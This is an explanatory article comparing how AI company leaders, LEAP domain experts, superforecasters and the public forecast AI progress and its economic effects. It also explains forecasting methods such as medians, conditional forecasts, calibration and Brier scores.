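# Why AI company leaders, domain experts, superforecasters and the public expect different things from AI

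## The four groups and how their expectations are measured

Four groups matter most in the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI): the leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models; domain experts, who build AI or study it or its effects for a living; superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events; and the general public. They disagree a good deal about how soon AI will be able to do the work that people now do, and about how much the economy and society will change when it can. Since 2022, researchers have asked the last three groups the same questions and recorded their answers as numbers. Company leaders mostly predict in words and when they choose, which makes their views much harder to compare with those of the other groups.

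*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when an AI model will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster's answer is 2028, the median expert's is 2030 and the median for the public is 2037. The question was part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the institute runs. When this round of the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could manage tasks that take a human expert about an hour and a half at this success rate. Before the round closed, METR, the group that makes the measurements, had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a newer model.

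There is no comparable forecast from the company leaders. The closest evidence is a collection of their public remarks, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) interprets as pointing to human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Leaders who believe this presumably expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks at least as soon, but that is an inference, since they have not answered that question. The order of the other groups also varies. Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, but slightly less progress overall in LEAP's first three rounds.

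### Speed and size

The eight-hour question covers how soon AI will reach a given ability, but not how much the economy and society will change as a result. A company might have software that does a day's programming unaided and still need years to reorganise its work around it, so a person can consistently expect fast progress and modest consequences.

Many experts seem to hold roughly that view. In the summer of 2026, LEAP participants forecast economic growth on the assumption that AI would progress rapidly up to 2030. The median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. These economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, so 5% would be a remarkable change. But fast-developing countries have already seen growth of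 that kind, so expecting rapid AI progress doesn't necessarily mean expecting an unrecognisable economy.

### How to read a forecast

A probability forecast states how likely an event is. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The survey's definition of AGI, one of many, requires a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

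The panel's vote will resolve the question, which means settling its answer under rules fixed in advance. Forecasting questions are usually settled with outside data, such as a benchmark score or a published employment figure. No statistical office records whether AGI exists, so the organisers will have to poll their own participants.

The median is the middle answer when a group's answers are put in order. If five people name 2027, 2028, 2030, 2040 and 2100, the median is 2030, while the average is 2045 because one answer is much later than the rest. The median shows roughly where a group stands, but it is a poor measure of how much its members agree. On many questions, LEAP also collects a range from each person. Asked what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, the median expert said 18%. A quarter of the experts said 9% or less, and another quarter said 30% or more.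 The typical expert was also unsure of their own answer, and placed the middle half of the possibilities between about 9% and 28%. Across all such questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty.

A conditional forecast predicts one thing on the assumption that another happens. The 5% growth figure is one example, and the experts' date for AGI is another. Their median year is 2050, *if* the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They give that condition only an 80% chance, and half of that 80% falls after 2050, so the implied probability of AGI by 2050 is closer to 40% than 50%. This estimate is rough because medians do not multiply exactly. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, the experts' forecast of growth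 after rapid progress can't be tested.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen. Checking this requires many settled questions. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions, which found that forecasts on four platforms generally matched the observed rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Far fewer questions about AI have been settled.

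Good calibration is also rather easy to achieve without knowing anything. Somebody who answers 50% to a long series of coin tosses is perfectly calibrated and no use to anyone. The Brier score corrects for this by rewarding forecasters who commit themselves and turn out right. It is the average squared gap between the probability given, *p*, and the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

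Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave him a 60% chance of staying scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if he stays and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if he goes. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Some tournaments use Brier's original version, which adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer and so doubles the score on a yes-or-no question, so scores from different studies are not always on the same scale.

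### Who belongs to each group

The AI company leaders are the chief executives and senior heads of AI firms. Almost every comparison includes the same few people: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI.

Domain experts are a much larger and more varied group. The 339 in LEAP's first three rounds included 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organisers looked for people a policymaker might consult, such as highly cited authors, economists who study technology, contributors to leading models and research staff at think tanks. Twelve had appeared on TIME magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI.

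The expert group overlaps with the companies, since twenty of its industry participants work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. So a gap between "the experts" and "the companies" is a gap between a few company leaders and a broad panel that includes some company staff.

The title "superforecaster" comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of volunteers, and each year it named the most accurate 2% of them superforecasters. Most current superforecasters earned the title in the tournament. The others did well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, and the company that runs the site then added them to its list.

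Kokotajlo (2019) reports in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* that about 70% of the top 2% of forecasters kept that status from one year to the next. If their results had been due to luck alone, most would have fallen back to the middle of the field. In the second year the best individual scored 0.14 on the doubled Brier scale, which is about what someone would score by saying 93% every time and being right 93% of the time.

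That is strong evidence of skill at a particular kind of task. The questions were mostly geopolitical (would a violent incident in the South China Sea kill at least one person in 2013?) and generally concerned events between a month and a year away. The organisers also chose them so that a sensible answer would lie between 10% and 90%. A forecast of AGI by mid-century is about a very different subject and looks much further ahead. Kokotajlo thinks superforecasters' good habits probably apply generally, but he says explicitly that the tournament gives no direct evidence about how predictable advanced AI is.

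The public group in LEAP consists of about 1,400 Americans, mostly people who had taken an active part in the institute's earlier studies. The organisers recruited extra Republicans over 50 and extra people whose education ended with high school, then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, sex, ethnicity, income, education and party. Even after weighting, the participants are probably more willing than most Americans to spend half an hour a month on forecasting questions.

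### The two main surveys

Most of the data for comparing the groups come from LEAP and an earlier project by the same institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Tetlock co-wrote the main papers on both, so the projects that compare superforecasters with other people come from the same research tradition that discovered superforecasters.

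| | XPT | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June to October 2022 | Roughly monthly since June 2025 |
| Experts | 80, of whom 32 specialised in AI | 339 in the first three rounds |
| Superforecasters | 89 | 60 |
| Questions | 172, some reaching to 2100 | Five or six in each round |
| Rewards include | Bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting other participants' forecasts | A fee for each survey, prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons |

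Participants in XPT gave forecasts, exchanged reasons in writing and could revise their numbers. The organizers hoped that experts and superforecasters would learn from one another, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* lists bonuses designed to encourage this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other to change its forecasts much.

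Researchers cannot wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100, but they can pay a bonus now for predicting other people's forecasts. If participants expect a panel of careful forecasters to be close to the truth, a bonus for predicting the panel's answer gives them a reason to look for the truth. But if the panel shares a mistake, the bonus goes to people who predict that mistake.

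According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk...*, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions by 2025, and the next batch comes due in 2030. Very few specialists answered some of the AI questions. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length on advanced AI, would affirm that AGI exists. The five domain experts who answered gave a median chance of 9% that he would do so by 2030, while about thirty superforecasters gave 1%.

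LEAP corrects several of these faults. It has many more AI specialists, and it will repeat its questions over at least three years, so it can track how the same people's views change. It includes questions about both the near future and 2040, so the organisers can eventually check whether people who do well on the near-term questions hold distinctive views about 2040. Experts receive about $167 for each survey and superforecasters about $83, though the median expert spends 44 minutes on it and the median superforecaster 90.

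The sample also has weaknesses. Of the 1,640 people on the organisers' full list of industry candidates, 57 completed a survey; much of the rest of the 76 came from referrals and transfers from other categories. Staff of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents, while the share of people with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, rose from 14% to 28%. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers to correct for both imbalances and find that their main results hardly change. This is somewhat reassuring, but weighting cannot show how the laboratory staff who declined would have answered.

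Participants also see background figures before they answer, and these can be wrong. For the question on work hours, the organisers gave a current share of 2%, but a later version of the underlying study implies about 4%. It is not known how much this lowered the forecasts.

### Forecasts and public statements

Neither survey reports results for company leaders as a group. Evidence of their expectations comes from interviews, essays, social media posts and company filings, and anyone comparing these statements with the panels' answers must first interpret them.

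Altman said in January 2025 that AGI would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's second term as president, which ends in January 2029, but "probably" could mean 55% or 90%. Mellers and colleagues recount that in 1961 the joint chiefs of staff put the odds of a successful invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs at roughly 30% and told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy apparently took this to mean much better odds. Altman's remark also came with no rule for deciding whether it had come true, so in 2029 its admirers and critics could look at the same systems and both claim to be right.

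AI company leaders sometimes give numerical probabilities. In December 2024, Musk put the probability that AI would exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by 2030 at about 100%, but he did not define what would count as exceeding it.

Other figures are not predictions. In 2024 Amodei wrote of economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, but he called this a "dream scenario", which may mean a goal to aim for. The median LEAP expert forecasts growth of about 6% there in 2050, even if AI progress is rapid. The gap of 14 percentage points therefore doesn't measure how much their expectations differ.

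Comparing Musk or Amodei with the median of 339 people also makes the distance look larger than a like-for-like comparison would. A panel's median leaves out its boldest forecasts by design, while the leaders who get quoted are individuals, and journalists have little reason to quote the cautious ones. It would be fairer to compare the quoted leaders with the quarter of experts who expect the fastest progress. Those experts expect AI to assist with at least 30% of work hours by 2030, while the median expert expects 18%.

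## AI company leaders: human-level AI within a few years

Around the start of 2025, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all expected AI to match or surpass people within about four years. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis said it might take five to ten years. By the end of 2026, Hassabis had moved most of the way towards the others' estimates, Musk had pushed back one of his predicted dates by two years, and Altman had begun to describe the transformation as already under way. Their most recent dates for human-level AI all fall before 2030.

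### How the forecasts have moved

Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that AI systems would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon'*, cites a version from the same meeting with a deadline two to three years away, or as late as January 2028. Because of the words "broadly" and "almost", an AI that was hopeless at one job in twenty might still qualify. Two months later, Anthropic told the US government more specifically that AI systems would equal Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by 2027.

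By September 2026 Amodei was arguing for a slowdown, which he hoped might give "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). He didn't say there when models would reach those levels, but an extra year or two would hardly matter if he thought they were decades off. At about the same time, he thought something terrifying could happen within months, Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*. He also said that four major diseases could stop being great unsolved problems for medicine in less than ten years, in a video for investors made ahead of Anthropic's first public share sale, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable*.

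Altman has changed the words he uses for advanced AI more than the dates he predicts for it. In July 2026, eighteen months after saying that AGI would "probably" arrive by January 2029, he announced on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and progress becomes hard to control. In September, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). In December, Altman said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" and that he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, as Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Taken literally, his statements put the singularity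 further away in December than in July. He probably doesn't mean anything precise by the word, so it is a poor guide to what he expects and when.

Hassabis has greatly shortened his forecast for AGI. In April 2026 he thought it very likely within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take a year, and in October two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on his interviews. Since August 2025, the latest date in his range has moved from 2035 to 2029. Kanchwala notes that other outlets cite longer estimates from early 2026, so his forecasts may not have shortened steadily. His standard for AGI is demanding, since it requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in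 1915.

Musk has moved his predicted dates back. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025, and would exceed all humans together in about five years (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). In December 2024 he repeated the 2025 date and put the chance of AI exceeding all humans together by 2030 at about 100%. By July 2026 he said only that this might happen within about five years, or by 2031, according to อินโฟเควสท์'s *อีลอน มัสก์ เตือน! AI ฉลาดกว่ามนุษย์ในอีก 5 ปี* (2026), a Thai news report on his interview with *The Economist*.

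In August 2026 Musk added that by the end of 2027 AI would outdo people at "anything digital", by which he meant any task that doesn't involve "shaping atoms". Marcus, a longstanding critic of such claims, regards this as the failed 2025 prediction with a new date. That is a little harsh, because the new claim leaves out physical work and is easier to check. But within weeks Musk was saying that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to the Russian news report *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026).

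The table lists the main statements, with deadlines converted to calendar dates. "Ability" means a claim about what AI will be able to do, and "effect" means a claim about what will happen to the world as a result.

| Leader and date | Claim | Deadline | Hedge or limit | Type | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "Broadly", "almost" | Ability | Gizmodo |
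| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment of 10–20% | Mid-2026 to mid-2030 | "Could" | Effect | Murphy and colleagues |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Models reach "critical levels of capability" | None given | A slowdown might add a year or two | Ability | PBS News |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Four diseases no longer major unsolved problems | Before late 2036 | "Could" | Effect | EconoTimes |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI, undefined | January 2029 | "I think", "probably" | Ability | Gizmodo |
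| Altman, December 2026 | "On the eve of the singularity" | None given | No confident prediction about 2029 | Ability | Sanders |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | 2030 to 2035 | "Maybe", possibly the early end | Ability | Murphy and colleagues |
| Hassabis, June 2026 | Ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times as fast | A century's change in a decade | No start date | Effect | 澎湃新闻 |
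| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with all human cognitive capabilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | A range of a year | Ability | Kanchwala |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | "Increasingly likely" | Ability | Murphy and colleagues |
| Musk, August 2025 | AI and robots replace all jobs | 2030 | "About right" | Effect | Murphy and colleagues |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI exceeds all human intelligence combined | About 2031 | It "may" | Ability | อินโฟเควสท์ |
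| Musk, August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Excludes physical work | Ability | Marcus |
| Musk, September 2026 | AI surpasses people in all fields | End of 2027 | 2028 at the latest | Ability | Jin |

The leaders' dates for AI abilities differ partly because they define the target differently. An AI could do every office job by the end of 2027, as Musk expects, and still be unable to discover general relativity. Hassabis gives the latest dates of the four, but his target may be the hardest, so he is arguably now as optimistic as anyone.

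### The case for short timelines

The leaders' argument starts with computing power. In the April 2024 passage, Musk estimated that the hardware devoted to AI was growing tenfold at least every nine months, in addition to "many, many software breakthroughs". This was an offhand figure, and in the same answer he also gave the period as a year and as six to nine months.

Companies can use extra computing power in several ways. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of progress. Pretraining means learning from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Test-time compute lets the model work longer on each answer, and agent scaffolding is the software that lets it use tools and carry out many steps in a row. Todd argued in March 2025 that all four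 would keep working through 2028, and he finds that they have so far.

Improvements of this kind come from multiplying the inputs. Going from ten units of computing power to a hundred produces roughly as much progress as going from one to ten. Companies therefore need exponential growth in hardware to keep up a steady pace, and the argument for short timelines depends on their ability to fund that growth for a few more years.

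Steady multiplication also makes early results easy to underrate. If a benchmark score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%, though it looks minor. Todd says he forecast slower progress than occurred, partly because he didn't fully appreciate this in early 2025.

Better models can also work alone for longer. By the spring of 2026, the METR time horizon had reached about three hours for software tasks at an 80% success rate. If, for illustration, it doubled every six months, it would pass a forty-hour working week after about 22 months, early in 2028, and a working month about a year later. Longer tasks require planning and correcting one's own mistakes, so a system that could do a month's work unsupervised in many fields would be close to what Amodei and Altman describe. These dates also roughly match the leaders' forecasts.

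Building AI consists largely of writing software and running experiments on computers, so AI may take over much of that work before it takes over other jobs. OpenAI aimed to have an "AI research intern" by the autumn of 2026 and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman announced in September 2026 that the company had its intern (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*). Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, said that its models finish over a third of day-long research tasks unaided.

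If AI speeds up AI research, each new generation of models can arrive sooner than the last, and that generation speeds up the research further. A simple model gives a ceiling for the effect. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their old pace, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

If a third of the work is automated, research goes one and a half times as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes when nearly all the work is automated, so the speedup depends heavily on whether OpenAI can get from an automated intern to an automated researcher. Patwardhan's figure can't go directly into the formula, because completing a third of the day-long tasks is not the same as doing a third of the work of building a model, which includes projects that take people months.

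An outside group estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Altman takes AI's role in speeding up its own development seriously enough to want limits on it. Sanders quotes him as saying that he isn't very confident that nothing would go wrong for people if a company started full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human input.

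The leaders' dates don't strictly depend on this feedback. In the illustration above, the trend reaches month-long tasks by early 2029 without accelerating, and feedback would bring that date forward. The feedback would also take AI further past human level afterwards, which matters more for Musk's forecast about all human intelligence combined than for Altman's about AGI.

The argument could fail if there isn't enough hardware. Hassabis said in April 2026 that computing power was the biggest bottleneck. A thousand automated researchers would still have to share the same chips for their experiments, and in the formula, time spent waiting for an experiment counts as work that AI hasn't removed. Sanders notes that many researchers doubt a very rapid acceleration is close, citing the complexity of the real world and limits on energy and computing power.

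The other weak point is the step from software to "almost all things". A computer can check much of a programmer's work automatically, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts. A negotiation or a year of managing a hospital ward is much harder to grade, and success at month-long programming tasks might not carry over to such work. The leaders are betting that it will, or that AI researchers, human or automated, will find other ways to teach these skills.

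### From ability to effects

The table's claims about AI's effects mostly come with vaguer or later dates. Amodei expects a lag in general because even a superintelligent AI would face bottlenecks in the physical world. *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust." An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but doctors would still have to give it to patients and wait to see what happened.

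Amodei's forecast about disease depends heavily on when the period starts. In an October 2024 essay, he made the timeline conditional on the arrival of powerful AI. In the investor video of November 2026, according to EconoTimes, he gave the period only as less than ten years. The two versions nearly coincide if powerful AI arrives in 2027, but they are most of a decade apart if it arrives in 2035.

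Hassabis expects much faster change, with a century's transformation in ten years. He didn't put this in terms of economic growth, but as a rough conversion, an economy growing at the rich countries' recent rate of 2% a year becomes seven times as large in a century. Growing that much in a decade would take about 22% a year, more than four times what the median LEAP expert expects in 2050 after rapid AI progress.

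Altman isn't sure that measured growth would be positive. He said in December 2026 that AI is "massively deflationary" and that GDP might go down while people's quality of life went up a lot. This is partly right, because a service that becomes free drops out of GDP even if everybody still uses it. But statisticians correct real GDP for falling prices, so cheaper goods alone wouldn't make it shrink. His claim is also hard to refute, because it allows society to become vastly richer without GDP rising. Todd finds no large effects on GDP or employment so far, although he thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic about AI's abilities.

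### Disagreements about jobs and pace

The leaders disagree more about jobs than about when human-level AI will arrive. Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment would match a severe recession by historical standards, but most people would still have work. Musk went much further in August 2025, when he replied "Your estimates are about right" to a post on X saying that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. Both forecasts could be right only if unemployment passed briefly through Amodei's range before reaching the level Musk expects.

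Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out a different vision in June 2026, which TechRadar reported in *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. The line in the title describes what they want but is little evidence of what they expect, since a company can sincerely dislike full automation and still sell the tools that bring it about. A month later, Altman called some of the visions of other companies "quite terrifying", without naming the companies.

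Hassabis puts less emphasis on jobs. He argues that the main value of AGI is in speeding up scientific discovery rather than automating everyday tasks, and he expects the public to feel the benefits first in health. Altman also expects big progress in medicine next, though he concedes that experts disagree widely about how much AI can speed up biology when experiments are slow and data are limited. Altman has said that the future could be "more like a Renaissance than an industrial revolution", while Hassabis compares it to ten times the Industrial Revolution.

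Other technology executives are less convinced. Gizmodo reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and that Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce has called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis". Suleyman's remark is about whether anyone should try to build superintelligence, so we can infer little from it about how soon he thinks anyone could.

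The leaders also disagree about whether people can choose the pace of AI progress. Musk considers rapid progress inevitable. Hassabis opposes hasty legislation and says "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". But Amodei wants the industry to slow down, and Altman has said governments will need to limit how intelligent AI can become relative to people. Such limits could make some of the dates in the table wrong even if the technical argument behind them was right.

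## Domain experts: large effects, mostly later, and wide disagreement

The median domain expert thinks AI will probably matter about as much as electricity did, but expects human-level AI roughly twenty years later than the company leaders do. Experts have moved their forecasts earlier since 2022, but not nearly enough to close that gap. They also disagree widely, and those who expect the fastest progress make forecasts much like Musk's or Amodei's.

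### What the median expert expects

In the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP experts how far AI would spread into work, transport and medicine. The table shows some of their answers. The last column gives the range containing the middle half of the forecasts.

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | About 4% in late 2024 | 18% | 9% to 30% |
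| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 | 0.27% in late 2024 | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Change in white-collar jobs, January 2025 to December 2030 | 6.8% growth if the recent trend continued | 2% growth | 4% fall to 5% growth |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from drugs AI discovered, 2040 | 1.6% expected in 2027 | 25% | 10% to 50% |

The median expert expects driverless cars to go from 0.27% of trips to 20% in six years, which would require their share to double slightly more than once a year. The median expert also expects AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030, one and a half times as much as all the country's data centres used in 2025, and 12% by 2040. The median forecast for daily use of AI for companionship or emotional support is 30% of adults by 2040, up from 6%.

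The forecast for jobs is much milder. White-collar employment would still grow, but more slowly than before, which is far from the 10–20% unemployment that Amodei has warned about. The experts were forecasting employment under all causes, so we can't attribute the whole shortfall of nearly five percentage points to AI. They are more pessimistic about entry-level hiring. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 expected people with a year's experience or less to make up about 8% of new hires at the largest technology companies in 2040. That share was 15% in 2019 and 2023, and had already fallen to 7% by the time of the survey.

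LEAP measures AI's overall importance on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is the rise of humans. In 2025 the experts gave, on average, a 63% chance that AI would reach at least level 8 by 2040. By spring 2026 they gave 70%, including 35% for level 9 or 10.

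The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average level expected by experts who took part both times rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06. Of all the experts and superforecasters who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by as much.

The experts differ most plainly from the company leaders on when AGI will arrive. Assuming that most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, the experts' median date for that is 2050, and the median expert gives a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century lowers the chance of AGI by 2039 to roughly one in five. All four company leaders' latest dates for human-level AI fall before 2030.

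The same experts expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2030, about twenty years before they expected AGI. The gap may be long partly because the survey defines AGI strictly, as a system that outdoes strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could do the work of every programmer, accountant and translator would still not qualify if it couldn't do enough of a trial lawyer's job. Most of the panel would also have to vote that AI had met the standard.

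### If progress is fast, or slow

In two later surveys, run between May and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to assume first that AI would progress slowly up to 2030 and then that it would progress rapidly. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while under rapid progress it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. The figures below come from the institute's survey on benefits and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

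| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | 1% | 5% |
| US cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These differences are large, but experts expect many of today's problems to persist even after rapid progress. About 2.5 million people died of the three diseases in 2023. The median expert thinks that twenty years after AI has caught up with the best human scientists, half a million people will still die of them each year. Many forecasters explained that the obstacles are poverty and weak health systems, which a new drug doesn't remove. A company leader might reply that a sufficiently capable AI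 would help with poverty too, and several forecasters also made that point.

Experts expect serious accidents or attacks even without assuming rapid progress. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often had in mind cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. The median expert also gives a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first release of an AI system for safety reasons.

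The figure usually quoted for experts' views on rapid progress by 2030 is 23%, against 28% for slow progress, both from the summer of 2025. The organisers asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030, so the answers aren't really probabilities of each outcome, as titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. An expert who was certain of moderate progress might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid". The 23% suggests that most experts think rapid progress by 2030 is a minority view and will remain one, but it doesn't measure how likely they think rapid progress is.

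### The surveys of AI researchers

LEAP's experts include many economists and policy researchers, so their expectations may differ from those of technical AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at top AI venues, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey. The researchers' combined forecast, which assumed that science continues without major disruption, was a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date is close to LEAP's 2050 for AGI, although the surveys used different definitions and the researchers answered two and a half years earlier.

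The researchers' date for a 50% chance hardly moved in six years, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a preliminary report on the next survey. It then became more than a decade earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT appeared. The timing suggests that many researchers were reacting more to a product anyone could try than to gradual progress in their own field.

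The researchers gave a far later date, 2116, for a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation. This is hard to reconcile with their 2047 date for tasks, because occupations are made up of tasks. The wording of the questions clearly affected the answers.

The headline years depend partly on statistical choices. Each researcher gave only three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, so an analyst has to fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and merge thousands of curves into one. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) made these choices differently and got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, which puts its midpoint at least 13 years before the headline midpoint of 2116. We should probably trust the direction in which these forecasts move more than any particular year.

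Researchers' forecasts are still moving to earlier dates. They answered the most recent survey in December 2024, and the full title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts released the results in September 2026, when the answers were nearly two years old, which is a long time in this field.

Individual researchers tend to be uncertain, not just the group as a whole. In 2023, 68% of them thought high-level machine intelligence was more likely to turn out well than badly. But almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

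*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys like these may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve, since people who thought AI was a dead end would be less likely to spend a career on it. If so, the surveys give earlier dates than experts as a whole would. However, Todd finds that experts mostly underestimated progress between early 2025 and the autumn of 2026.

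### The argument for the middle

The LEAP experts explained their forecasts in over 460,000 words, and their explanations include an argument that AI's effects will be large but delayed. Someone could therefore actually hold this middle view, although a median can also fall in the middle because half the group believes one extreme and half believes the other.

Experts who expect fast progress rely mostly on trends. One noted that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing four- to tenfold each year, and that at this rate AI would be able to complete tasks lasting weeks or months by the late 2020s. Many added that AI could begin to improve itself. On driverless cars, they cited the operator Waymo, which was more than doubling in size every year and collecting data that would make its cars safer. These arguments closely resemble those of the company leaders.

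The experts with slow forecasts doubted that the curves would keep rising. Growth in nature tends to follow an S-shape, fast in the middle and flat at the end, and several thought the fastest part was over. They also worried about shortages of energy and good training data. Many believed that even moderate progress would need a different kind of AI from today's language models. Some distrusted the people making the promises. One called Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code "a fantastic dud", and another recalled how long Musk had been predicting self-driving cars.

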